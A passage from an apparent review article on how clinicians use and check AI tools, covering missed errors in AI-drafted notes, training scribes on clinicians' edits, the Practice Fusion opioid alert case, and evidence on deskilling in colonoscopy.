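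Broad specialty groups did not differ significantly, so much of the variation seems to come from individual habits. This makes averages hard to interpret. If a hospital's clinicians edit 90% of drafts, each may skip one draft in ten, or one clinician in ten may never edit while the others edit every draft. Someone reading a signed note can't easily tell whether the clinician who signed it usually edits drafts.

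### Errors that get past review

Researchers need drafts with known errors to measure how well clinicians catch them. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) that used replies to patients' messages instead of visit notes. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, and could edit the replies before sending them. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

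For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians failed to fix the error, and the average physician missed about two thirds of the errors. Only one physician dealt with all four. Physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. So in roughly another quarter of cases, they edited the draft but left the error in place, which makes an edit weak evidence that a clinician has checked the whole text. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians rated the drafts trustworthy and 75% rated them safe to use.

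In the simulation, physicians left most of these errors in the drafts they reviewed. The study had no control group of physicians who answered the same messages without drafts, so it does not show that the drafts led to more errors. A busy doctor can also give outdated advice or forget a warning when writing from scratch.

Clinicians seem to treat drafts more sceptically in daily work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies and nearly always had to edit them. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting, who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the draft for 58% of the messages and from a blank reply for the rest. Only 43% of the replies that started from a draft, or about a quarter of all messages, used more than a tenth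 of the draft's text.

This is consistent with the simulation. Clinicians can reject a poor draft without finding its errors. They presumably keep the drafts that look right, which would include a fluent reply with one outdated fact.

Hospital summaries provide some evidence of the same problem. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot on 100 admissions in which residents edited a smaller share of AI-generated summaries than of physician-written ones. But the attending physicians who reviewed the summaries flagged more inaccuracies in the AI-generated ones. The attendings may have looked harder for mistakes in these if they knew AI had written them. Still, the result is a reason not to treat light editing as a sign of a good draft, as a hospital might if it judged a scribe by how little clinicians changed its notes.

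Review can work well for some kinds of error. According to *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many of those errors were probably wrong words, which are easier to spot than omissions. *For the record* also cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing, which is a strong incentive to go faster.

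Clinicians might notice omissions more easily when they have their own version to compare with the draft. The Yale students had their own notes, which scored about the same on average after they saw the AI's, except on the chief complaint. Talwalkar and colleagues report that 26 of the 47 students thought the AI note had left out important details. A student who had written down the patient's answers could see what was missing, but a physician who starts from a draft has to rely on memory.

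The average combines gains and losses, including five students who lost at least 20 points out of 100. Nine of the 12 students with the lowest original scores improved, and 8 of the 12 with the highest scores got worse. The AI note may have helped weaker students and distracted stronger ones, but this pattern could appear even if the note had no effect, because scores that are unusually low or high partly by chance tend to move towards the average on a second rating.

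The contrast with the physicians is suggestive at best. The students had up to 48 hours to revise a single note, while the physicians had 18 messages to answer. The AI notes had no planted errors, and raters scored the quality of the students' notes without counting how many of the AI's mistakes remained. To test whether writing first helps, researchers would need to give the same faulty drafts to clinicians who had written their own notes and to clinicians who had not.

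### Whether editing declines with use

Clinicians who find few errors in their first hundred drafts could reasonably read the next hundred less carefully, but it is not known whether they do. Cho and colleagues analysed notes from about 16 months, long enough to follow individual clinicians, but they combined all the months. Guo and colleagues did not measure changes over time either, and they note that editing may change as clinicians gain experience.

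Even if clinicians edited less over time, they might not be reviewing less carefully. The drafts may have improved. Like the Toronto doctors, some clinicians in the Irvine interviews had learned to speak in ways that suited the scribe, for example by recapping the plan for each problem at the end of the visit, which can leave less to correct in the draft. Others may stop using the scribe for the sections it handles badly, which would also reduce their edits.

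Time spent on notes is also an unclear measure of how carefully clinicians check them. At Providence, an American health system, after-hours documentation time has fallen among clinicians who use a scribe. They may have better drafts to start from, may be finishing their notes during the day, or may be checking them less thoroughly. The first two would benefit clinicians without harming patients, but hours logged in the record system can't distinguish them from less thorough checking.

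To detect a decline in review, researchers need to know how many errors the drafts contained. Suppose independent reviewers compare 100 drafts from clinicians' first month with the recordings and find 50 errors, 40 of which the clinicians had corrected. A year later, 100 drafts contain 20 errors, and the same clinicians correct 10. Corrections have fallen by three quarters. The share of errors caught has fallen from 80% to 50%, so the clinicians' review has become less effective or the remaining errors have become harder to spot. Ten errors reach the record in both periods, so patients are no worse off.

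As with risk scores, researchers could separate these two explanations by showing new and long-term users the same planted errors. They would still have to randomise when clinicians started using the scribe, because early adopters may always have been quicker or more trusting readers.

### When software reads the record

An error left in a note after review can be copied into later notes. Language models now also summarise records that may contain text from other language models. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) simulated one round of this with intensive care records from before language models were in use.

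For each hospital stay, a language model rephrased a passage in one of the notes, then made a second version that added a diagnosis found nowhere else in the record, worded as an unresolved possibility. Another model summarised the stay from the whole record twice, once with each version of the passage. Liu and colleagues counted the diagnosis as carried over if it appeared only in the summary of the record that mentioned it. Because both records contained the same rephrased text, the rewording alone could not explain a difference between the summaries.

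The main model carried over into its summaries 24.6% of inserted diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rates for five other models ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first group and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second. The summaries almost always presented the diagnosis as a possibility, and at most 0.6% of them stated it as confirmed. The summaries' standard quality scores hardly changed, so a hospital that monitored only those scores would miss the carried-over diagnoses.

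The summarising model was told to use only what was in the notes and to keep any hedging, and it largely did so. The two models that wrote the most accurate summaries of the original records also carried over the most inserted diagnoses, perhaps because they left out less in general. Better summarising software may therefore not solve the problem. Unlike the clinician who reviews the first draft, it has no obvious way to detect that the doctor never considered a diagnosis in the signed note.

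The inserted diagnoses were not always as unfounded as intended. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases judged that only 14 of the insertions were possibilities the record did not support. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. (Liu and colleagues had deliberately chosen a sample in which half the diagnoses were carried over, so seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often this happens.)

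Accurate AI text can affect later summaries too. Liu and colleagues also inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into the records. When these made up half of a record, an AI judge rated the final summary's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when the added text was snippets copied from clinicians' notes. Having a model rephrase clinicians' text made almost no difference, so the cause seems to be the content of the AI summaries rather than their wording. The effect was modest, at about half the variation between repeated summaries of the same record.

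No clinicians used the summaries to make decisions, so the simulation doesn't show that doctors would believe the inserted diagnoses. A doctor can ask the patient, check the test results, or dismiss the suggestion as implausible. The simulation also didn't have clinicians review each draft before another model read it, which would remove some of these diagnoses. But the emergency department study of patients with heart failure showed that a few words in a note can change which tests physicians order. A clinician who finds "possible pulmonary embolism" in both a progress note and a later summary may also think that two people suspected a clot, when one model has repeated what another wrote.

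The simulation covered only one round, so it can't show whether such diagnoses accumulate or disappear over time. If each new summary drew only on the previous one and kept a quarter of these diagnoses, about 6% would remain after two rounds. But real records also keep the original note, and a diagnosis may be easier to notice in a short summary than in a long record.

### Learning from clinicians' edits

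Companies that make AI scribes can use clinicians' edits to train the next version. These edits are attractive as training data because experts make them as part of their normal work, and they show exactly what those experts wanted to change. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this works. Most of the team had ties to Abridge, which makes a widely used scribe, and they had access to data from 30,000 visits in which an AI scribe was in real use.

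They estimated that in more than 45% of edited notes, clinicians had added information that the model's input did not support. Most of this information may well be true. For example, a doctor might press on the patient's calf, say nothing, and later type "left calf tender" into the draft. This edit makes the note more accurate, but a model trained to produce the edited note from the recording learns to write down examination findings that nobody mentioned. It may then invent a finding for the next patient.

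Jeong and colleagues tested this on hospital summaries. Clinicians' real edits to AI drafts are not publicly available, so they had a language model revise AI drafts to match summaries clinicians had written, then trained three small models on the results. After training, the models' summaries were closer to the clinicians' but contained more unsupported statements. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale.

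When the researchers removed unsupported edits before training, the models still came closer to the clinicians' summaries, and what they wrote remained about as well supported as before. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten hospital stays, with similar results. They judged the original model's summary better supported in eight of the ten when they compared it with the summary from the model trained on all the edits. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine.

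Ten stays is a very small sample, and simulated edits may be tidier than those a tired doctor makes at the end of a clinic. For one of the three models, the filter also matched clinicians' judgement of whether the record supported an edit in only 78% of the cases checked.

Filtering clinicians' edits doesn't remove the errors they missed. If a company treats every signed text as correct, each missed error counts as approval of the draft. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, so the training data from their replies would contain about twice as many approvals of faulty drafts as corrections. Clinicians who sign drafts unread would provide the most approvals. A company could instead have reviewers check a sample of signed notes against the recordings and train on their corrections, but it would have to pay for expert work it had hoped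 to get free from clinicians' edits.

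## What remains when the support is removed

Years of using decision support software may change clinicians' judgement in ways that last after the software is removed. To find out, researchers need to observe how clinicians work without it. They get few chances to do this because hospitals rarely switch off a tool that seems to work.

### Habit, belief and skill

A clinician who works differently after the support is removed may have kept a habit, changed their mind about what is usual or right, lost a skill, or gained one. A habit may fade once the clinician practises something else, but a mistaken belief needs correcting and a lost skill needs retraining. A gained skill is a reason to train people with the tool.

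Suppose that for two years a hospital's software has ranked heart failure above pulmonary embolism for most breathless patients. The day after the hospital switches it off, a breathless patient arrives with a sore calf after a long flight. In the table, a "never-user" is a similar clinician who has not worked with the software.

| What persists | What the clinician does | Observation that would identify it |
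|---|---|---|
| Habit | Orders the heart failure test first, without much thought | Names a clot as readily as a never-user when asked to pause and list dangerous causes |
| Changed belief | Considers a clot but thinks it too unlikely to test for | Gives a lower estimate of the chance of a clot than a never-user, even with time to think |
| Lost skill | Doesn't see that the flight and the calf pain matter | Does worse than a never-user on cases with known answers, even when trying hard |
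| Gained skill | Asks about the calf sooner | Does better than a never-user, including on unfamiliar cases |

Clinicians may miss more clots either because they have come to think clots are rare or because they have become worse at recognising them. Counting needless scans as well as missed clots helps distinguish these causes. Clinicians who have come to think clots are rare will also order fewer needless scans, while those who have lost skill will not.

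### A prompt that an opioid maker paid for

The largest study of a lasting effect concerns the pain alert in Practice Fusion, a record system that doctors got for free. The company made money partly by selling alerts to drug manufacturers. It admitted the facts in the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which describes its talks from 2013 onwards with an opioid maker that Li and Zhou identify as Purdue Pharma. The two companies discussed screening patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but instead developed an alert to increase sales. Practice Fusion calculated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 more patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in revenue. The companies signed a contract worth about $960,000 in March 2016.

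The prompt went live that July, in three steps:

1. An alert encouraged the clinician to record a pain score from 0 to 10.
2. If the patient had scored 4 or more at least twice in three months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, a second alert suggested a questionnaire about the pain and its effect on the patient.
3. If the patient had scored 4 or more twice in four months, or had chronic pain and a completed questionnaire, a third alert called for a treatment plan and offered a drop-down menu.

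The menu had nine options in alphabetical order, including non-opioid painkillers, physical therapy and referral to a specialist. One option was "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)". Long-acting opioids release the drug slowly and carry a greater risk of overdose. A federal guideline from March 2016 advised clinicians to prefer non-opioid treatments for chronic pain and, if they started an opioid, to begin with a short-acting one. Staff at both companies read the guideline while designing the prompt but left out its recommendations.

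The clinician still had to choose from the menu. The prompt probably influenced that choice by raising the subject of pain at visit after visit and listing a risky drug as one ordinary choice among nine. This selective elevation applied even to patients with moderate pain who had never taken an opioid.

In December 2016 Practice Fusion reported to Purdue that prescribing was shifting from short-acting to long-acting opioids. Practice Fusion's figures also showed that pain had fallen in only 39% of patients on long-acting opioids, the lowest share for any treatment it compared. The prompt nevertheless stayed on until spring 2019 and fired about 230 million times. The company later agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

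### A smaller fall in prescribing

Li and Zhou used prescription records from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. They compared 5,401 physicians who had adopted Practice Fusion with about 52,000 who worked in the same areas and specialties but used other record systems. The averages below are long-acting opioid claims per physician per year.

| Period | Practice Fusion physicians | Comparison physicians | Difference |
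|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt (2013–2015) | 16.2 | 17.5 | −1.3 |
| Prompt active (2016–2018) | 13.7 | 13.9 | −0.1 |
| Prompt removed (2019–2021) | 9.5 | 8.7 | +0.8 |

The exposed physicians at first prescribed fewer long-acting opioids than their neighbours in the comparison group, but they cut back less and so ended up prescribing more.

After adjusting for the physician, the area and the patients, Li and Zhou estimate that the prompt raised claims by 5.9% while it was active and by 11.6% afterwards. The raw averages suggest a larger lasting effect, but its size depends on what one assumes would have happened without the prompt. The exposed physicians' claims averaged 9.5 a year after the prompt ended. That is 28% above the roughly 7.4 expected if their claims had fallen by the same number as the comparison group's, and 17% above the roughly 8.1 expected if they had fallen by the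 same percentage.

The 5.9% is an average over the whole exposure period, including 2016, when the prompt was on for only half the year, which helps explain why the effect was larger after the prompt had gone. Li and Zhou's yearly estimates show the gap between the groups widening while the prompt was active and then levelling off. The later period also includes the first few months of 2019, before the company removed the prompt, so it isn't a completely clean measure of what remained.

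### How the influence could build up

Li and Zhou explain these results with a model of a physician's beliefs. The physician starts with prior odds that a long-acting opioid is the right treatment, given what they know about the patient. An alert multiplies those odds for the case at hand. Each year of exposure also raises the odds from which the physician starts, and this learned increase remains when the alert has gone. The physician prescribes if:

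prior odds × learned increase × effect of the alert ≥ c₁ / c₂

Here c₁ is the loss from prescribing the drug needlessly and c₂ is the loss from withholding it from someone who needs it. Suppose the two losses are equal, so the physician prescribes when the odds reach 1. Suppose also that a patient's condition gives prior odds of 0.7. If the alert multiplies the odds by 1.3, they rise to 0.91 and the physician doesn't prescribe. Now suppose each year of exposure multiplies the prior odds by 1.2. After one year, the same patient and the same alert give 0.7 × 1.2 × 1.3, or about 1.09, and the physician prescribes. After three years, the odds without the alert are 0.7 × 1.2³, or about 1.21, so the physician prescribes even when no alert appears.

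To estimate how much of the effect came from learning, Li and Zhou trained a machine-learning model on data from 2013 to 2018. It predicted that exposure added an average of 2.4 long-acting opioid claims per 10,000 claims of all kinds, close to the observed 2.3. When they set the learned part to zero, the predicted effect fell by 54%, to 1.1.

This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the alert's immediate effect stayed the same from year to year. In a simpler analysis, exposure added 1.2 claims per 10,000 in 2016, a further 1.1 in 2017 and a further 1.2 in 2018, so the average effect over the three years is about 2.3. If the immediate effect is 1.2 in every year, the rest, about half, must come from learning.

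The effect could have grown for reasons other than learning. The prompt was active for twice as long in 2017 as in 2016. It required repeated pain scores, so it may have fired more often as scores accumulated in patients' records. Patients who started a long-acting opioid in 2016 may still have been taking it in 2018. The 54% is better read as the share that learning would explain if none of these factors contributed. Li and Zhou also caution against simply extending it to the years after the prompt.

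### Old patients, new workplaces and publicity

The effect may instead have lasted because long-acting opioids are addictive. Patients who started taking them because of the prompt may have kept asking for them after 2019, in which case the patients would have changed, not the physicians' judgement.

Li and Zhou found that exposed physicians prescribed long-acting opioids to 2.8% more patients during the exposure and 4.3% more afterwards, with no clear change in the supply per patient. This suggests that existing patients weren't receiving ever larger amounts, but the later count would also include any patient who started in 2017 and continued until 2020. Insurance claims from 43 million privately insured people are more informative because they identify first-time users of Purdue's products. Spending on these new users rose in areas with more Practice Fusion adopters relative to other areas,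 and the association was stronger after 2019 than before. However, the claims don't identify the prescriber, so they can't show that the exposed physicians wrote the prescriptions.

Physicians who changed workplace provide another test because they had mostly new patients. Among those who moved to a different city after 2019, exposed physicians had about 14% more long-acting claims than expected, though this estimate was only borderline significant. The excess was about 15%, and clearly significant, among physicians who changed their main affiliation. It was larger still in the small group who moved to another state, where they usually could not keep treating their old patients.

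These results make it unlikely that existing patients explain the whole effect. They are also evidence against a habit tied to a particular clinic's routines, because such a habit should have weakened when clinicians moved to another clinic.

If physicians had come to believe that long-acting opioids were appropriate for more patients, some should have changed their minds when they learned that a drug company had paid for the prompt. Li and Zhou used Google searches for "Practice Fusion" in 2020 and 2021 as a measure of awareness. The lasting effect was about 22% in states with below-median search interest and 9% in the others. It was about as large in states that limited opioid prescriptions as in states that did not.

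The search data are a crude measure, though. People also search for a company's name to log in to its software, and national search interest did not jump when the settlement became public. States with more searches may have differed in other ways.

The effect also seemed to depend on experience. It was largest among physicians with no recorded long-acting opioid claims in 2015 and disappeared at around three claims. Physicians who already had their own view of these drugs may have learned less from the prompt. But heavier prescribers also had more room to cut back as prescribing fell overall, and Li and Zhou's published model does not appear to separate this general decline from the effect of experience.

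A more basic objection is that Li and Zhou did not observe who saw the prompt. They inferred exposure from the record system each physician reported using between 2011 and 2015. Some physicians may have stopped using that system, and others may have treated few patients in pain. If these errors were random, they would make the estimated effect too small. But physicians did not choose their software at random. Practice Fusion was free, and practices that wanted a free system may have been slower to follow new opioid guidance for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

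The two groups had similar trends before 2016, but Li and Zhou had only three years of data to check this. They also tested how far the trends could have drifted apart for other reasons before the result became uncertain. At the usual 95% level, the effect held up if the assumed drift was at most three quarters of the largest yearly drift before the prompt, but not if it was as large as that drift. The evidence for a lasting effect is therefore reasonably strong, but its exact size is less certain.

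Of the four possibilities, a changed belief fits best. A general loss of skill is less likely, since antibiotic and antipsychotic prescribing showed no comparable rise. Habit is harder to rule out, because a doctor can take a habit to a new job, and Li and Zhou often use "habit" and "belief" interchangeably. Nobody asked these physicians when they considered a long-acting opioid appropriate. Written cases could have separated habit from belief. If exposed physicians had recommended the drug for more patients even when they had to justify the choice, that would have pointed to belief.

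### Unaided colonoscopy in Poland

The most widely discussed evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer). In examinations without AI, this rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The confidence interval for the 6-point fall was 1.6 to 10.5 points.

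The same doctors were still using the AI on other days, however, because a trial at the centres switched it on or off by date. The study therefore shows how doctors performed on days without AI during a period of regular use. It can't show whether the decline would have lasted if the AI had been removed permanently.

The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it seems unlikely that within three months they forgot what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less when AI was helping. A habit of searching less of the screen could carry over to colonoscopies without AI, and would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

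The patients and the workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. The decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but the adjustment could not account for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

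In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. This is hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on skill. If AI helps and nothing else had changed, the rate should have been above 28.4%. The doctors' own searching may have deteriorated so much that AI only partly made up for it, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it may also be due to chance.

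The fall was 15.1 points among the five female doctors and 2.9 points among the 14 male doctors, the latter not statistically significant. It was larger at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates. If those rates had been high partly by luck, some decline was likely anyway. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely than other adenomas to become cancer, hardly changed.

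The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after exposure to AI, and mentions seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) question the interpretation more than the data in their published reply, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that clinicians who can rely on a tool for one part of a task practise that part less and focus more on others, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

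This is a fair point about how to judge a loss, but the Polish study contains no evidence that the doctors had improved at anything else. Even if they had, the loss would still have affected patients examined on a day without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with it off. In their response to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their work as hypothesis-generating rather than definitive.

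### Studies that found no loss, or a gain

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing removal. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, it measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

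| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After its removal, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its initial rate. The inexperienced group's unadjusted rate was higher than at the start, at 36.3%, but the three doctors with the lowest initial rates did only 56 of that group's 476 examinations after removal. When the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each examination, the gain nearly disappeared (odds ratio 1.03).

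Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their results are consistent with this but don't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio after the AI was removed ran from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their detection rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a fall as the one in Poland. The experienced doctors had also gained nothing from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and a less careful search could reduce detection of those the most.

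For the inexperienced doctors, an average of about 17 months separated the examinations done before AI was introduced from those done after it was removed. Ordinary experience gained in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss. It found that detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and that doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster.

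Training with AI may even make doctors better at working without it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it, using the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies each doctor performed after training. The doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss (12.5% compared with 7.1%).

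With 6,000 patients, these differences are statistically clear, but the comparison is between only three doctors and three others. Nobody randomly assigned the doctors to their training, and one unusually good trainee could account for much of the gap. The doctors who had trained with AI also seemed to spend about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although this figure was missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught them to look more thoroughly. If so, training with AI gave them a good habit, and perhaps also made them better at recognising polyps. Comparing how many polyps each group spotted in identical video clips of fixed length would help to separate the two effects.

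This study used the same AI product as the study by Budzyń and colleagues. One possible reason for the opposite results is that trainees may learn what to look for by seeing the software mark lesions, whereas experts have little to learn from it and may only search less. The evidence is too limited to establish this, and the Norwegian trainees did not keep a clear advantage.

### Inherited errors and errors that clinicians learn to avoid

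Detection rates show whether clinicians find more or less without the software, but not whether they now repeat its mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments with a simulated diagnostic task (*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, 2023). Some participants classified images with suggestions from an AI that made a consistent kind of error, and they kept making the same error after the suggestions stopped.

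The participants seem to have learned a wrong rule, because a general loss of skill would not produce errors that matched the AI's. The experiments are the clearest evidence that people can adopt a tool's mistakes, but they are weak evidence about clinicians. The participants were learning an artificial task and had no medical knowledge they could use to question the AI, whereas a doctor who has treated hundreds of patients with a disease has much better grounds for noticing that a suggestion is wrong. The participants also moved straight from working with the AI to working without it, so the experiments can't show whether the error would have lasted for weeks.

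Software can also have the opposite effect, by pointing out mistakes that clinicians then learn to avoid. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a study of a tool that the Kenyan company Penda Health used in 15 clinics. The tool checked the clinician's record during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red result, with red for the most serious concerns. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it.

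Clinicians with the tool came to trigger fewer red results. They seem to have been avoiding some errors before the AI prompted them, which would be a gain in skill. But the tool checked what clinicians had written, so they may have learned to take a fuller history, or only to record more of what they were already doing. The tool also stayed on, so they may have been careful because they knew it was checking. To establish a gain in skill, researchers would have to switch the tool off for some of these clinicians and have doctors assess both groups' care without knowing which group is which.

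Whether software teaches or replaces a skill may depend on when it helps. The tool in Kenya let clinicians make their own decisions and then commented on them, while a polyp detector marks the lesion as soon as it appears. Li and Zhou cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in a Turkish high school, where students did better during practice with an AI tutor, but those who relied on it did worse once they lost access. None of this research compared the two kinds of help in clinicians.

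### A standard that shifts with the cases

Software might also change clinicians' standards without advising them, by changing which patients they see. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a long series of dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When the researchers made blue dots rarer, participants began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same happened with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. The shift persisted even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist it.

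Suppose software identifies the patients with the most obvious signs of sepsis and sends them to a specialist team, so the ward doctor sees mostly milder cases. If the doctor's standard shifts in the same way, patients who used to look only moderately unwell will start to look septic. The doctor would still know the signs of sepsis and might not notice that the standard had moved. If the hospital then removed the software, the doctor would order too many urgent tests until the obvious cases became common again.

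This could change a clinician's sense of what is normal, but it doesn't fit the two main studies well. The Practice Fusion prompt changed what physicians saw on the screen, not which patients came to them. The polyp detector did not hide any polyps. The effect is more likely with software that sorts patients before a clinician sees them.

No one appears to have tested for this kind of shift in clinicians who use decision support. Research on rare targets is also a reason for caution, because people who search images for something rare tend to miss it more often, rather than see it where it is absent. Researchers could test for the shift fairly simply by giving clinicians the same borderline cases before a hospital introduces the software, a year later, and after its removal, and asking each time which patients need urgent treatment. Clinicians at hospitals without the software would judge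 the same cases on the same dates.

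## When clinicians contest a suggestion

A doctor may accept a doubtful suggestion from the software because their standards have shifted and they see nothing wrong with it. A doctor whose judgement is intact may also accept it, because objecting takes time and can bring professional risks.

Clinicians contest a suggestion when they question, edit or override it, or look for evidence against it. They may still reach the same conclusion as the software. For example, if the software ranks heart failure first for a patient with a sore calf, a doctor who agrees that heart failure is most likely but also orders a test for a clot has contested the ranking.

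### Noticing, judging and acting

The doctor has to notice that the calf pain doesn't fit the ranking, judge that the mismatch is worth pursuing, and have the means to pursue it. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* sets out similar requirements for human oversight. Clinicians need the knowledge to assess an output, the mental space to think about it, the authority to decide, and a way to intervene that changes what happens to the patient.

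Defaults can weaken each of these steps. If a draft note omits the calf pain, the doctor has less to notice. If the ranking, the score and the draft all point to heart failure, the doctor's doubt may seem too small to raise. Acting can also be difficult, because clinicians can edit a draft but usually not a score, and a junior doctor may need a consultant's approval for a scan that the score suggests is unnecessary.

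The remedy depends on which step has failed. Explaining the ranking might help a doctor who hasn't noticed the problem, but not one who has noticed it and has no time to contest the suggestion because other patients are waiting.

Asking the software to reconsider a suggestion is a poor substitute for checking it. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites an evaluation of ten language models in which asking "Are you sure?", without adding clinical information, lowered diagnostic accuracy. The models changed more correct answers than incorrect ones. The paper recommends comparing the output with the patient's history, the examination and the evidence for the suggestion. It also argues that clinicians should be able to contest the objective behind an output. A model that ranks treatments from an insurer's point of view could get every fact right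 and still put the wrong treatment for the patient first.

### What an override rate can hide

As with alerts, an override rate is hard to interpret by itself. A low rate may mean either that the software makes good suggestions or that clinicians accept them passively.

| | Good tool, attentive users | Poor tool, passive users |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 40 | 200 |
| Wrong suggestions that clinicians override | 30 | 32 |
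| Correct suggestions that clinicians override | 10 | 8 |
| Total overrides | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong suggestions that stand | 10 | 168 |

Both hospitals have an override rate of 4%, but clinicians at the second accept almost 17 times as many wrong suggestions. Reviewing only the overrides would be even more misleading than comparing the rates, because the second hospital would look slightly better, with 80% of its overrides justified compared with 75% at the first. Reviewers need to check a random sample of all suggestions, including those that clinicians accepted.

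A hospital could also move from the first column to the second over several years with no change in its override rate, if the software got worse while clinicians checked it less.

Even informative overrides achieve little if nobody reviews them. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* discusses TREWS, a sepsis alert system in which each dismissed alert recorded a clinician's disagreement with the software. These disagreements affected the institution only where staff measured and reviewed the patterns. The paper therefore distinguishes contestability from answerability, which requires a named institution to respond to a challenge with reasons and record the outcome. Clinicians who repeatedly contest the same bad suggestion without getting an answer may reasonably stop contesting it.

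### Time, justification and colleagues

In *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) started from an AI system that marks signs of diabetic eye disease at a Danish hospital. To reduce anchoring, they built a prototype with extra steps that prompted ophthalmologists to "hear the story first", justify their decision and consider the opposite conclusion. The six ophthalmologists who evaluated it recognised the danger of anchoring and thought the steps could help them stay focused, but they worried about the time involved and disagreed about whether accuracy would improve. They saw more value in the steps for complex cases.

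The concern about time is realistic. Denmark's 383 ophthalmologists were responsible for nearly 700,000 patients in 2018, or about 1,800 each. One extra minute per patient would add about 30 hours to each ophthalmologist's work. But six people's impressions of a prototype can't show whether that time would be well spent.

Requiring clinicians to give a reason only when they override a suggestion can make overrides rarer, because accepting takes one click while overriding takes a click and a sentence. The requirement may still be worthwhile if it prevents careless overrides of an accurate tool. A hospital could avoid favouring acceptance by asking for reasons for a random sample of decisions, whether or not the clinician followed the advice.

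Colleagues' expectations can have the same effect. The general practitioners interviewed in Cornwall felt they had to justify *not* acting on a worrying score, partly because colleagues might later read the record. Such expectations could grow with use, because once most doctors in a department follow a score, a doctor who departs from it has more to explain, even if the score is no more accurate than before.

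### How mock jurors judge disagreement

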